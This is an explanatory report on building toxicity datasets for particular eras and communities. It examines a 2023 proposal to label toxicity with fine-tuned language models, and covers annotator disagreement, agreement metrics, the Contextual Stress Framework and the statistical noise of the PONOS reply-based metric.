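# Using fine-tuned language models to build toxicity datasets for particular eras and communities

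## What is a toxicity dataset, and why would one era or community need its own?

A toxicity dataset is a collection of texts, each labeled, most simply as "toxic" or "not toxic". Toxic speech is speech that people judge abusive, hateful or offensive. Researchers and software companies use these datasets to build programs that detect such speech and to test how well the programs work.

Most toxicity datasets apply one standard to all their texts, regardless of who wrote them or when. That works badly for a historian studying seventeenth-century pamphlets, or for the moderator of a forum whose members greet each other with words that outsiders take as insults. This problem has led to interest in datasets for a single era or community. A 2023 proposal would use a language model, fine-tuned on writing from that era or community, to do much of the labelling.

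### How people make one

Someone collects texts, writes a definition of toxicity, has people label each text by it, and merges their answers into one label per text.

Toxic comments are a small minority on most sites, so a random sample would waste much of the labellers' time. Most collectors instead search social media for posts that contain words from a short list of hateful terms, according to the review of existing datasets in *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations* (Madhyastha, Founta and Specia, 2023). One widely used set of about 25,000 tweets started from a list of 1,000 such terms. An insult that is missing from the list will mostly be missing from the dataset too, which is a serious problem for studying periods whose insults have since gone out of use.

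Wording the question takes some trial and error. For their survey in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues first asked people what they look for in a "hateful", an "offensive" or a "toxic" post. They chose "toxic" because the answers about it covered the widest range of behaviour.

The labellers are usually crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. They normally see a comment without the thread or article that prompted it. Often three to five of them label each comment, and the dataset's makers keep the average or the majority answer.

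*Something Just Like TRuST* (Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau, 2025) shows the whole process of building a toxicity dataset with more care than usual. The researchers hired six undergraduates from Indian, Chinese and white backgrounds, trained them in three rounds, and settled disputed labels by majority vote. That gave them 11,498 labelled posts. The models that did best on those posts then labelled the rest of the dataset, which has nearly 300,000 posts. Machine labelling is not unusual, and the harder question is whose standard the model applies.

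### What the labels are for

The main use of a toxicity dataset is to train a detector, a program that takes in a text and returns a toxicity score. For years the standard detector has been Perspective API, an online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered free since 2017. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 tested Perspective as a detector, 61 used it to score language models, mostly on what they write, and 50 used it to measure toxicity in online discussion. Another 29 used it to filter training data, removing flagged text before a language model trains on the rest, and the remaining 18 were critiques. A crowdworker's rating of a Wikipedia comment, used to train a detector, can therefore affect what a language model trains on and how safe the finished model looks.

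Perspective is still running as of early December 2026, but according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service stays active only until 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate to another tool. Jigsaw's stated reason is that AI has advanced and demand for a standalone tool has shrunk. Perspective's scores were never very stable, because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers used a later version to rescore a well-known set of prompts, with the text unchanged, about 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%.

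### One definition and several standards

Much of this work goes back to a definition in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017), published at Jigsaw. The paper uses 127,820 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue about articles. Human raters marked a comment as toxic if it was a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make you leave a discussion". Perspective defines toxicity in nearly the same words.

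Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2023) object in *On the definition of toxicity in NLP* that this definition offers nothing to measure and depends on "highly subjective cultural terms". In *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (2025), they add that what counts as "rude" or "disrespectful" varies between individuals, communities and cultures, and that raters disagree even about a sentence as plain as "I don't like you".

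The other half of the definition, about leaving the discussion, seems more solid because one could in principle count who leaves, but toxic posts evidently make some readers stay. Hartmann and colleagues point to an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds made them spend less time there. They also found that the raters' instructions, unlike the published definition, let a rater mark a comment toxic for rudeness alone, whether or not it would drive anyone away, so the labels depend heavily on what counts as "rude".

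The definition leaves the judgement to the reader ("make you leave"), which is sensible when the reader belongs to the conversation but causes problems when the reader is an outsider.

*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective, a tool that scores text for toxicity, gave "Wussup, n*gga!" a score of 90% and "What's up, bro!" a score of 7%. Speakers of African-American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, understand the first phrase as a harmless greeting that serves the same purpose as the second. The same word from an outsider can be serious abuse, so no single label based on the words alone is right for both cases.

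The meaning of "fag" also depends on the country. In Britain, a "fag break" is a cigarette break, while in American usage "fag" is a slur for a gay man. British people know the slur too, so a British dataset could not list the word as harmless, and a labeller would need to see the sentence as well as know the country. Meanings also change over time. Berezin and colleagues note that "nice" meant "foolish" in the 1300s, and they would treat it as toxic in letters of that time. That probably goes too far, since calling someone foolish is not always abuse, but a present-day labeller would miss any insult the word did carry.

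### How far human labellers disagree

Surveys can show how common the problem is beyond these two examples. In the largest, Kumar and colleagues had 17,280 people in the United States rate 107,620 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan (an anonymous message board) on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". Each comment got five ratings, and on 85% of comments the five were not all the same.

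That figure exaggerates how much people disagree, because the researchers deliberately picked more comments from the range where raters had split in a pilot study, and because even a difference between "slightly" and "moderately" toxic counts as disagreement. Ratings were far apart on 7.5% of comments, with a variance of 3 or more out of a maximum of 4.8. People also disagreed about why comments were toxic. When all five raters found a comment toxic, they chose the same categories for it (such as insult, threat or profanity) only 0.4% of the time.

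Toxicity ratings vary with who the rater is. With other traits held constant, LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times other raters' odds of calling a comment toxic. The odds were 1.84 times as high for people to whom religion is very important as for people to whom it is not important, and 1.48 times as high for past targets of online abuse as for everyone else. Gender made no significant difference. The differences in probability are smaller than these ratios may suggest. If other raters flag 30% of comments, a group with 1.64 times the odds flags 41%.

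The overall rate at which a group flags comments as toxic also doesn't show which comments it flags. Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) compared groups comment by comment in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*. They recruited three pools of American raters: African American, LGBTQ, and a control pool of people who were neither. Each pool gave five ratings to each of 25,500 news comments, for 382,500 ratings in all. On average, the pools barely differed. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of the LGBTQ pool, and the difference between the control and African American pools was not statistically significant.

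But on about 12% of comments, the African American pool's mean rating was at least one point away from the control pool's on a four-point scale, and the figure for the LGBTQ pool was almost the same. The gaps ran in both directions, so they cancel out in the averages. About 71% of the comments with such a gap mentioned an identity group, compared with roughly half of those with no gap. Some of the gaps must be due to chance, because a mean of five ratings is noisy, and comments about identity may be harder for anyone to rate. Still, it looks as if using labellers from a particular group would change which comments are labelled toxic much more than how many.

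Raters' beliefs may matter more than their group membership. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 people rate 15 posts and then answer questions about their attitudes. Five of the posts were hostile to Black people. Black raters gave these an average offensiveness score of 3.85 out of 5, slightly higher than white raters' 3.59. The association with racist beliefs was far stronger. Raters who scored higher on a scale of those beliefs tended to find the posts less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51, where 0 would mean no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one. More conservative raters were also more likely to find posts in African-American English toxic. Fifteen posts is a small sample, but a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, found a similar but weaker association between racist beliefs and ratings of anti-Black posts.

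Labels also change when the same kind of rater gets more information. In a 2019 study, Sap and colleagues told some raters that a tweet was probably in African-American English, and the share of answers calling such tweets offensive to someone fell from 42.5% to 33.1%. Madhyastha and colleagues showed people Reddit comments with and without the post that had prompted them, and people judged more of the comments toxic when they saw the post. Labelling comments in isolation may therefore make the labels either too strict or too lenient.

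### Putting numbers on agreement and accuracy

This makes it hard to judge how good a detector is, because somebody's labels, called the reference labels, have to serve as the correct ones. Suppose historians read 100 letters and mark 20 as toxic. A detector flags 25 letters, including 15 of the historians' 20.

- Precision is the share of flagged items that are correct: 15/25 = 0.60.
- Recall is the share of true items that the detector found: 15/20 = 0.75.
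- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

The detector's labels match the historians' on 85 of the 100 letters, 15 toxic and 70 harmless. Some of this agreement could be due to chance. The historians labeled 20% of the letters toxic, so a detector that flagged a random 25% would be expected to match them on 65% of the letters: 5% labeled toxic by both (0.25 × 0.20) and 60% labeled harmless by both (0.75 × 0.80). Kappa measures agreement beyond that level, with 0 for pure chance and 1 for a perfect match. Here it is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57. A detector that never flagged anything would match the historians on 80 letters but have a kappa of 0.

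Real labellers show the same effect. When Sap and colleagues asked raters in 2019 whether a tweet could offend anyone, pairs agreed 76% of the time, for a kappa of 0.48. When they asked whether the tweet offended the rater personally, pairs agreed 74% of the time, but kappa fell to 0.30 because most answers were "no", which makes agreement by chance more likely. The trained students who labelled data for Atil and colleagues reached 0.56 on toxicity by a closely related measure, and the earlier datasets cited in that paper range from 0.46 to 0.64. Reference labels in this field are therefore the majority opinion of people who agree with each other moderately.

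An F1 score means little without the share of toxic texts in the test set. On 982 test posts from the same dataset, Perspective had a precision of 0.48, a recall of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.59. But 47% of those posts were toxic, so a program that flagged every post would have had a higher F1, 0.64, with a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 1.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and prompting

Most newer detectors start from a language model. The model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, the first and largest round of training, in which it learns to predict words across an enormous amount of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen body of text. Prompting steers the model with instructions or examples in its input and, unlike fine-tuning, doesn't change the model itself.

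Atil and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting. They fine-tuned RoBERTa and BERT, two older and smaller models, on the students' labels, and got F1 scores of 0.79 and 0.78. Among the much larger models that they only prompted, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored 0.77, and o4-mini scored 0.79. They conclude that fine-tuning consistently performs better. But with 982 test posts, a gap of a point or two is within sampling error, and the prompted models are long out of date, so it seems fairer to say that the two methods were about equal in 2025.

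Fine-tuning can use either labeled or unlabeled text. Here the models trained on labeled posts and so learned the students' standard. The 2023 proposal would instead fine-tune a model on unlabeled writing from an era or community, in the hope that the model learns the group's standard from that writing.

Language models can also write the text in a dataset, but this report is about labelling text that people wrote. *Cobra Frames* (2023) used GPT-3.5 to invent speakers, listeners and situations for offensive statements, about 33,000 combinations in all, and *Toximatics* (Das and Balke, 2024) used language models to produce 19,800 pairs of an utterance and a setting. Such collections are useful for studying how a setting changes what a sentence means, but invented settings are not evidence of what a real group of people said or took offence at.

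## What has been proposed, and whose norms would it measure?

The 2023 proposal appears near the end of *On the definition of toxicity in NLP*, a short paper by Berezin and colleagues that is mostly about what toxicity is. They define toxic speech as speech that causes stress "by contradiction of accepted morality and norms of communication", given the situation and the surrounding words. An insult at a funeral is toxic by this definition because it breaks a rule the mourners accept and someone feels stress as a result.

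The method has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a language model on a corpus from one fixed context, such as British writing of the seventeenth century.
2. Use the model to find breaches of that context's norms through the negative reactions they cause.
3. Extract the norms behind those reactions and label the breaches, which gives a dataset for that context.

Suppose a letter from 1650 tells how a guest called his host a Jesuit and the host threw him out. A present-day labeller might see only the name of a religious order. The host's anger suggests that the word was a serious insult in that house, and a model trained on thousands of similar letters might learn to treat it as one.

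Berezin and colleagues propose training a model on a period's texts and then fine-tuning it to detect violations. But the models they suggest, Llama 2 and GPT-4, were already trained on huge amounts of mostly modern text. Training such a model on old books is itself fine-tuning, and it leaves much of the modern knowledge in place. It is also unclear what would teach the model to recognise a violation. The method is attractive because nobody has to label examples by hand, so the examples would have to come from whatever reactions the corpus describes.

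The closest cited precedent is a study of Reddit by Chandrasekharan and colleagues, who used language models to analyse 2.8 million comments that moderators of 100 large subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) had removed over ten months. They found that some norms held across most of Reddit, some in certain groups of subreddits, and some in only one. This is encouraging evidence that a model can help find local norms. But the study started with comments that moderators had already chosen to remove, and a collection of seventeenth-century pamphlets comes with no such decisions.

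### The argument, premise by premise

The case for the method depends on five claims.

1. The purpose of toxicity detection is to save people from stress, so stress is the thing to measure.
2. Societies adopt norms to prevent what causes stress, and people feel stress when someone breaks them.
3. Norms differ between places and periods, so the same words can be toxic in one and harmless in another.
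4. Breaches of norms provoke negative reactions, and worse breaches provoke stronger ones, so the reaction shows roughly how much stress a breach caused.
5. Texts from a period describe both behaviour and reactions to it, so a model trained on them can learn the period's norms.

The best supported of these claims is that norms differ. Besides the disagreements among raters, there is evidence that the same people behave differently depending on where they are. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022) compared how often regular users of political subreddits posted toxic comments in their home communities and elsewhere. Regulars of the three most toxic communities behaved differently elsewhere. Regulars of the left-wing and socialist communities, where toxicity was low, became more toxic elsewhere. Personality alone can't explain these changes, because the users are the same. Local norms are a plausible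 explanation, though people may also be ruder among political opponents.

The claim about stress is harder to use than it looks because a sensor can detect stress without revealing its cause. Someone may have the same pulse after reading a cruel joke as after reading a bad diagnosis. Berezin and colleagues chose stress because it seems objective. It can be measured through hormones in blood or saliva, heart rate, or pupil size, and they cite work in which combinations of such signals identified stress with over 90% accuracy. The researchers also describe a survey method, by the economists Krupka and Weber, in which people earn money for judging how socially appropriate an action is. This measures norms more directly, but it also needs living participants. For a historical corpus, only the written reactions remain, so the whole method depends on the link between breaches of norms and reactions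 to them.

That link is weaker when the method uses it in reverse, to infer a breach from a negative reaction. Even if every breach provoked a negative reaction, some negative reactions would have other causes, because people also react badly to unwelcome news and to opinions they don't share. Some breaches will also leave no visible reaction, as when neighbours ostracise someone and stop writing to them. Berezin and colleagues list gossip, ostracism and confrontation as responses, but only confrontation regularly produces an angry reply that a model could find next to the offending words.

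A model trained on a corpus may also learn the wrong kind of norm. Psychologists distinguish between descriptive norms (what people commonly do) and injunctive norms (what people approve of). The 2023 definition concerns "accepted morality", so it requires injunctive norms, but a language model trained to predict the next word learns mostly what is common. If pamphleteers constantly called each other liars, the model will give "liar" a relatively high probability in a pamphlet, even if the targets were furious. It could still learn about their fury if they wrote about it, but exposure to the period's style alone would not be enough.

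The paper contains no experiment, and none of the three steps includes a check on whether the labels are right. These omissions matter more because Berezin and colleagues claim, without evidence, that the method will help solve the problems of toxicity detection, "eliminating its biases and increasing its performance". A model fine-tuned on seventeenth-century books would pick up the prejudices of the people who wrote them. A historian may want that, but it conflicts with the claim that the method eliminates bias.

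### Was "nice" an insult in the fourteenth century?

The paper's one historical example, "nice" in its old sense of "foolish", shows how much work the third step would involve. Berezin and colleagues are right that the word could be insulting. A post on the Anglo-Norman Dictionary's site, *Word of the month*, calls it "an Anglo-Norman insult" and says people used it to disparage other people, actions and sayings. The Middle English Dictionary gives the noun *nīce* the meaning "a fool" and quotes a chronicle of about 1338 that describes a king called Carice as "a nyce" who loved no peace. In *The Canterbury Tales*, Chaucer's Wife of Bath says women want to hear that they are wise and not at all "nyce", so people evidently minded the word.

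In other passages from the same period, the word isn't used to insult anyone. The Middle English Dictionary's entry for the adverb *nīcelī* ("foolishly") includes a passage from about 1398 about a dove that is "nyseliche" curious because she sits in a tree and looks around. Another quotation, from about 1387, is a rule that no man should "niseliche" go in without the bishop's permission. The poet John Gower wrote of fools in general that many a "nyce" fails at hawking because he calls his hawk back with an empty hand. In *William of Palerne*, a romance of about 1350, a speaker uses the word in self-reproach: "I am unwise and wonderfully nice", in modern spelling.

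The word also had several meanings at once. Wiktionary dates the senses "fussy", "scrupulous" and "wanton" to the fourteenth century. It dates a rarer sense, "strange", to the fifteenth, but its example comes from Chaucer's *Troilus and Criseyde*, written before 1400. In that passage, Chaucer says that words people once prized now seem "wonder nyce and straunge". A dataset that labelled every "nice" from the 1300s as toxic would therefore wrongly include passages about a dove, a rule about visiting and the history of words.

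None of these quotations comes from a private letter, so they can't show how often letter writers used the word to hurt someone. They do show that, besides the date and the dictionary meaning, a labeller would need to know which sense the writer intended, whom the word described, and how that person took it. The 2023 definition implies this, because it requires both a broken norm and stress, and a word alone can't establish either. The example is a good warning against reading old texts with modern meanings, but a poor example of a label.

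### From the 2023 definition to the Contextual Stress Framework

Berezin and colleagues returned to the idea in March and May 2025 with papers that tested it. In 2026 they rewrote the work as a position paper, *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, which replaces that test with a more careful theory, the Contextual Stress Framework. The May 2026 text still compares two detectors' scores with PONOS, the share of replies to a post that are negative, but that comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning on a group's writing gives better labels.

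In this framework, Berezin and colleagues assign toxicity to an event rather than to a text. An event consists of a text, its context and an audience. The context includes the relationship between the people, the setting and what happened before. A joke between two friends and the same joke from a manager to a new employee are two events, so they can have different scores.

For each audience, the framework uses two quantities. One is the perceived violation, meaning how far that audience thinks the words broke a norm. The other is the attributable stress, meaning the stress or disruption that the words caused, leaving out whatever came from other sources. A combining function turns the two into a single score, and the score is zero if either quantity is absent. The total for the event is a weighted sum over audiences:

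total = w₁ × f(v₁, s₁) + w₂ × f(v₂, s₂) + …

Here v is the perceived violation, s is the attributable stress, f is the combining function and w is the weight of each audience. In the examples below, all quantities run from 0 to 1 and the weights add up to 1.

The zero rule is meant to protect speech that is painful but legitimate. Suppose the score is violation multiplied by stress. A doctor's warning may cause stress of 0.9, but it breaks no norm of the consulting room, so it scores 0 × 0.9 = 0. A guest who uses the wrong fork may break a norm to the degree of 0.6 without upsetting anyone, which also scores 0. Other functions satisfy the rule too, such as taking the smaller of the two numbers, but they can give different results. If violation and stress are both 0.5, multiplication gives 0.25 and taking the smaller number gives 0.5. With a cut-off of 0.4, the event would count as toxic under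 the second function but not the first.

The change from "accepted" norms in 2023 to "perceived" violations in 2026 matters because an accepted norm is a fact about a group, while a perceived violation is a fact about one audience. The 2023 method assumes that a model can discover a group's accepted norms. But two audiences can perceive the same remark differently without either being mistaken. The 2026 wording therefore fits the evidence on raters much better. It also means that nobody can calculate a total without first deciding which audiences to count and how much weight to give each, a decision that the 2023 paper did not mention.

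Berezin and colleagues now also make more modest claims. They call the framework a way of measuring harm, not a moral theory or an enforcement policy, and say that perfect measurement is not the goal. They accept that reactions can be "noisy", that groups can coordinate to make a harmless post look disruptive, and that a system will often lack the context it needs. When context is missing, they want the system to express uncertainty or pass the case to a person.

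They are less convincing on legitimate speech. They list whistleblowing, satire and protest among the things that a stress-based definition might suppress, and reply that toxicity requires a perceived violation as well as stress. That reply works for the doctor but not for an employee who reports fraud, whose managers may well perceive a serious breach of loyalty and feel a great deal of stress. The zero rule only protects speech that the audience already considers acceptable, so the result depends on whether the audience's norms are good.

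### When the group accepts abuse

The opposite case, in which a group accepts abuse, is more serious, because the abuse breaks none of the group's norms and a method that measures breaches of those norms will miss it. *A Just and Comprehensive Strategy for Using NLP to Address Online Abuse* (Jurgens, Chandrasekharan and Hemphill, 2019) raised this problem well before the 2023 proposal. The paper supports respecting community norms, because moderation tools that ignore them remove harmless posts and lose people's trust. But it also points out that some communities celebrate behaviour that the wider world considers harmful. One of its examples is r/fatpeoplehate, a subreddit devoted to mocking fat people.

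That subreddit existed for mockery, so a sympathetic comment would be the most likely to draw an angry response there. If negative reactions are used to find norm violations, a model fine-tuned on the subreddit could miss the abuse and also label kindness as toxic.

Some harm also involves no stress. Jurgens and colleagues give the example of "keep up the weight loss!", which is friendly in a dieting group and dangerous in a group that encourages anorexia. Members of the second group may be glad to read it, perceiving no violation and feeling no stress. The framework would then score the remark zero on both counts, although it may help to make somebody seriously ill.

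*Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022) suggests that toxic speech often fits in with its surroundings. The researchers defined a subreddit's norm as the share of its comments that are toxic. They kept only subreddits where this share was stable from month to month and at least two percentage points away from the average of 2.4%. The median abusive account exceeded the local norm in only 16.7% of its home communities. When abusive accounts did break a norm, they posted a median of 3.55 times as much toxic content as was usual there.

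So a detector that flags only departures from the local level of toxicity would miss many abusive accounts in most of the places where they spend their time. This suggests that a method which learns norms from what is common will treat a lot of abuse as normal. It doesn't prove that the other members approve, because the researchers measured a descriptive norm, and nearly everyone in a subreddit where 6% of comments are toxic might dislike those comments.

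Repeated abuse may also weaken the reactions that the method relies on. According to *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, a 2025 systematic review, bystanders who often encounter hateful content tend to become desensitised and to intervene less. *Exposure to hate speech deteriorates neurocognitive mechanisms of the ability to understand others' pain* reports that exposure also dulls people's response to the pain of others. If this is right, the places with the most abuse could have the fewest objections to it, and a model would treat the silence as acceptance. But in the survey by Kumar and colleagues, past targets of online abuse were more likely than other people to call a comment toxic, so the desensitisation evidence probably applies more to onlookers than to targets.

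### What the weights do to the score

The result can depend heavily on the choice of audience. Suppose a forum has 100 readers, of whom 95 are regulars who think insults against a certain group are normal and 5 belong to that group. When someone posts such an insult, the regulars perceive no violation, so they each score 0. The 5 targeted readers perceive a serious violation and feel stress, so they each score 0.8.

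If every reader has the same weight, the total is (95 × 0 + 5 × 0.8) / 100 = 0.04, which is below any sensible cut-off for toxicity. If the targeted group gets half of the weight, the total is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is ten times as high even though the post, the readers and their feelings are the same.

| Weighting rule | Weight of the targeted group | Total |
|---|---|---|
| By amount written, if the targeted group wrote 1% of the text | 1% | 0.008 |
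| Every reader counts equally | 5% | 0.04 |
| Regulars and targeted group count equally | 50% | 0.4 |
| Only the targeted group counts | 100% | 0.8 |

With a cut-off of 0.2, the post counts as toxic once the targeted group has a quarter of the weight. Under the 2023 definition, the result would arguably have been zero for everyone, including the 5 targeted readers, because the insult doesn't contradict any norm the forum accepts. The 2026 framework is better in this respect because it at least takes those 5 readers into account.

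The row for the amount written is the relevant one for a fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning on a forum's posts implicitly gives more weight to members who write more, because they supply more of the training text. The comparison is rough, since a language model does not average people's feelings, but a group that wrote 1% of the posts will have little influence on what the model learns to predict. Members who left because of the abuse stop contributing altogether. The imbalance would be far greater in a seventeenth-century corpus, since most of the people its writers insulted left no writing of their own.

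### Declaring an audience

Berezin and colleagues respond to this objection by asking dataset makers to declare whose perspective the labels represent, what context is missing and how they handled disagreement. They also want to separate measurement from enforcement. A system would report separately how risky the text looks by itself, how far it seems to violate a norm, how much stress or disruption it causes and how uncertain these estimates are. It would give a recommendation about what to do with the post as another output. On this view, a score of 0.04 among regulars measures how they received the insult, not whether it is acceptable, and a platform can still remove the post.

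This is a good answer for some purposes, such as a historian's study of what shocked readers in 1650. If a pamphlet full of abuse against Catholics did not offend Protestant readers, that is a finding about those readers, and labelling the pamphlet toxic by modern standards would hide it. The historian should describe the result as "no norm breach among Protestant readers", which is more accurate than "not toxic".

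The answer is less helpful to anyone who needs one label per text, which includes most people who train detectors or filter training data. They have to combine several audiences' judgments into one number, and stating the weights does not justify them. Giving every reader the same weight lets the majority in the forum decide whether the minority has a complaint, even though equal weights sound neutral. Giving the targeted group half of the weight protects its members, but then any group with a claim to be a target can ask for the same treatment, including the managers whom the whistleblower exposed. Deciding between such claims is a political choice, which Jurgens and colleagues would have platforms, policymakers, users and moderators make together. They cite the philosopher Nancy Fraser's point that a dominant group's norms about participation tend to perpetuate inequality. Their procedure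 is reasonable for a website, but it cannot be used for a period from which nobody is alive to take part.

A written policy could also define toxicity without reference to an audience. Berezin and colleagues reject this because a policy specifies what action to take and does not by itself specify what someone is measuring. This seems too quick, because they quote Meta's definition of hateful conduct as direct attacks on people on the basis of protected characteristics, and a labeller could apply that definition to the insult in the forum without asking how anyone felt. The insult would count as hateful however many regulars enjoyed it. But this brings back a single standard for everyone, and a list of protected characteristics from the 2020s is an anachronism for learning what people in 1650 found offensive.

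A more recent proposal also uses community standards but takes them from the people who suffer the harm. *Harm is not Universal* (Xu, Thieme and colleagues, 2026) studies AI-generated images of people with dwarfism and people who are blind or have low vision. Researchers with long-standing ties to each group tested image generators and listed six recurring harms per group, such as showing adults with dwarfism as children or fantasy characters. Two disability organisations checked and refined the resulting guidelines, which five experts then used to label 2,400 images. Existing detectors had classified every image as safe, but the experts found harm in 32.2% of the images of blind or low-vision people and 37.5% of the images of people with dwarfism.

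Here the audience is chosen before any labelling, and the standard is written down, so others can dispute it. In a trial on 100 images the experts agreed well, with a kappa of 0.97 for dwarfism and 0.65 for blindness, though their agreement can't show that most members of either group would judge the same way. Xu and colleagues had experts do the labelling to spare members of the two groups from offensive images, so even in this case some people judged on behalf of others. Models did not learn the standards easily, and with additional help in the prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.50 for one group and 0.78 for the other. Smaller fine-tuned models were sensitive to later changes in the guidelines, so a group that revised its views might need a newly trained model.

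These results concern images and two living, organised groups, so they don't carry over directly to old letters or forum posts. But the comparison helps clarify what the 2023 method would measure. A corpus from r/fatpeoplehate represents the people who posted there, so a model fine-tuned on it would at best reproduce their standard. To learn what fat people thought of the same posts, researchers would need to use a different corpus or ask them.

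## Do negative reactions show that a norm was broken?

Berezin and colleagues cite research from social psychology to justify inferring a broken norm from a negative reaction. They write that a negative reaction to a breach is "culture-universal and proportional to the inappropriateness of the triggering behaviour". Psychologists have good evidence that people everywhere think worse behaviour deserves a stronger response, but there is much less evidence that one can infer a broken norm from an angry reply.

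### How people respond to a breach

The main evidence comes from Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*. They surveyed 22,863 people about ten scenarios, such as someone taking too much from a shared resource, listening to music on headphones at a funeral, or answering an insult with violence. For each scenario, participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was, and also rated four responses: making an angry remark, gossiping about the person, avoiding them in future, and doing nothing.

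The less appropriate a behaviour seemed, the more appropriate it seemed to punish it. Averaged over the 57 countries, the correlation between the appropriateness of the behaviour and that of the response was −0.77 for angry remarks, −0.67 for gossip, −0.39 for avoidance and +0.57 for doing nothing. The direction was the same in almost every country, which supports the term "culture-universal", at least for people's opinions, but not "proportional", because a correlation shows only that two things tend to vary together. Each country's correlation also comes from just ten pairs of averages, and averaging hides disagreement between individuals.

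In the same study, participants rated doing nothing as the most appropriate response in 31 countries, and an angry remark in the other 26. This suggests that people will often stay silent, though Eriksson and colleagues point out that the finding applies only to fairly minor breaches. But a lot of rudeness is minor, so a method that detects it only when someone objects will miss much of it.

People also substitute one response for another. In countries where participants thought confrontation less appropriate, they tended to think gossip more appropriate. A model that reads only public replies would therefore find fewer breaches in a society that prefers gossip to confrontation, even if people there broke norms as often as people elsewhere.

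The 2023 paper misreads this study when it cites it for the claim that norms are consistent within countries and largely independent of the domain. Eriksson and colleagues found consistency in people's views on how to respond to a breach, which is a separate question from what counts as a breach. The study is therefore not evidence that a whole country shares one set of norms, or a reason to build one dataset per country.

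None of this evidence is about online replies. Participants also rated what would be appropriate, which may differ from what they would do. Somewhat reassuringly, people reported using a response more often in countries that rated it as more appropriate (correlations of 0.40 to 0.60), but these are self-reports about everyday life. Forum readers can scroll past a rude post, answer it under a false name or bring in friends to help, options that have no close equivalent at a funeral.

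The strength of a reaction also depends on who is reacting. *Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) compared 398 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and China. Participants in China felt more discomfort at uncivil behaviour than those in the United Kingdom, and did more to control it. The same amount of anger could indicate a minor breach in one group and a serious one in another. Some breaches may even raise a person's standing. *How norm violators rise and fall in the eyes of others* used scenarios about train tickets and found that punishing rule-breakers can prevent them from gaining power in observers' eyes.

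### From a reaction back to a breach

One experiment is more relevant to the method because its participants had to infer a norm from a reaction. Hareli, Kafetsios and Hess (2015), in *A cross-cultural study on emotion expression and the learning of social norms*, showed 1,135 people in Germany, Israel, Greece and the United States three photos of a tea ceremony. Two members of the group held the cup one way and a third held it differently, while the others looked on with angry, sad or neutral faces.

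Participants rated how likely it was that a norm had been broken on a scale from 0 to 6. The average rating was 3.82 when the onlookers looked angry, 3.17 when they looked sad and 2.24 when they looked neutral. Anger was the best signal of the three, although in Greece sadness worked equally well. This is a reason to count angry replies instead of all negative ones.

Participants were much worse at working out what the norm was. When asked how someone should behave in the ceremony, only about 48% of the Germans, 30% of the Israelis, 29% of the Americans and 15% of the Greeks described the rule correctly. The 2023 method has to extract the norm as well as detect the breach, and this result suggests that extracting the norm is harder. It should be easier with written replies than with photos, because people can write what bothered them.

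The third person in the experiment always held the cup differently, so Hareli and colleagues couldn't measure how often people see a breach where there is none. Whether the method works depends largely on that rate. Suppose that 50 of a forum's 1,000 posts break a norm, and that mostly negative replies follow 80% of those 50 and 10% of the other 950. The method then flags 40 real breaches and 95 harmless posts, so only 30% of the flagged posts are real breaches (40 of 135). If just 2% of the harmless posts drew such replies, the share would be 68% (40 of 59).

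Even the worse of these results would be useful for finding candidates. A reader would expect to find about 7 breaches in 135 random posts from the forum, compared with 40 in the same number of flagged posts. Negative reactions may therefore be a decent way to choose posts for people to review but a bad way to label them.

### PONOS and its sampling error

In 2025 Berezin and colleagues turned the idea into a metric called PONOS (Proportion Of Negative Observed Sentiments), the share of a post's replies that are negative. A person or a language model judges which replies are negative, and a post counts as toxic if its score is 0.5 or higher.

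Most posts get few replies, so the score is very noisy. In their comparison from May 2025, Berezin and colleagues had 273 replies to 56 messages, fewer than five per message. Suppose 40% of a community would object to a post, so that its score ought to be 0.4 and the post ought to pass. If it gets four replies from random members, two negative ones are enough to reach 0.5:

- The chance of no negative replies is 0.6⁴ = 0.13.
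- The chance of exactly one is 4 × 0.4 × 0.6³ = 0.35.
- The chance of two or more is what remains, about 0.52.

So the post gets the wrong label slightly more than half of the time. With fifty replies, the chance falls to about 10%.

Much of the error with four replies comes from ties, but no cut-off would make so small a sample reliable. If the rule required more than half of the replies to be negative, it would mislabel the post only 18% of the time. But if 60% of the community objected to a post, the stricter rule would miss it 52% of the time, compared with 18% under the original rule.

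The researchers' March 2025 paper acknowledges the problem but understates it, giving a score of 0.5 ± 0.25 for a post with two replies. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 0.35 for p = 0.5 and n = 2. An error of 0.25 would be right for four replies. A post with two replies can only score 0, 0.5 or 1.

All of these figures generously assume that the people who reply are a random sample of the community. If people who object are twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a post to which 40% object will get about 57% negative replies (0.8 out of 1.4). More replies then make a misleading majority more likely. With fifty replies, the negative share reaches 0.5 about 88% of the time.

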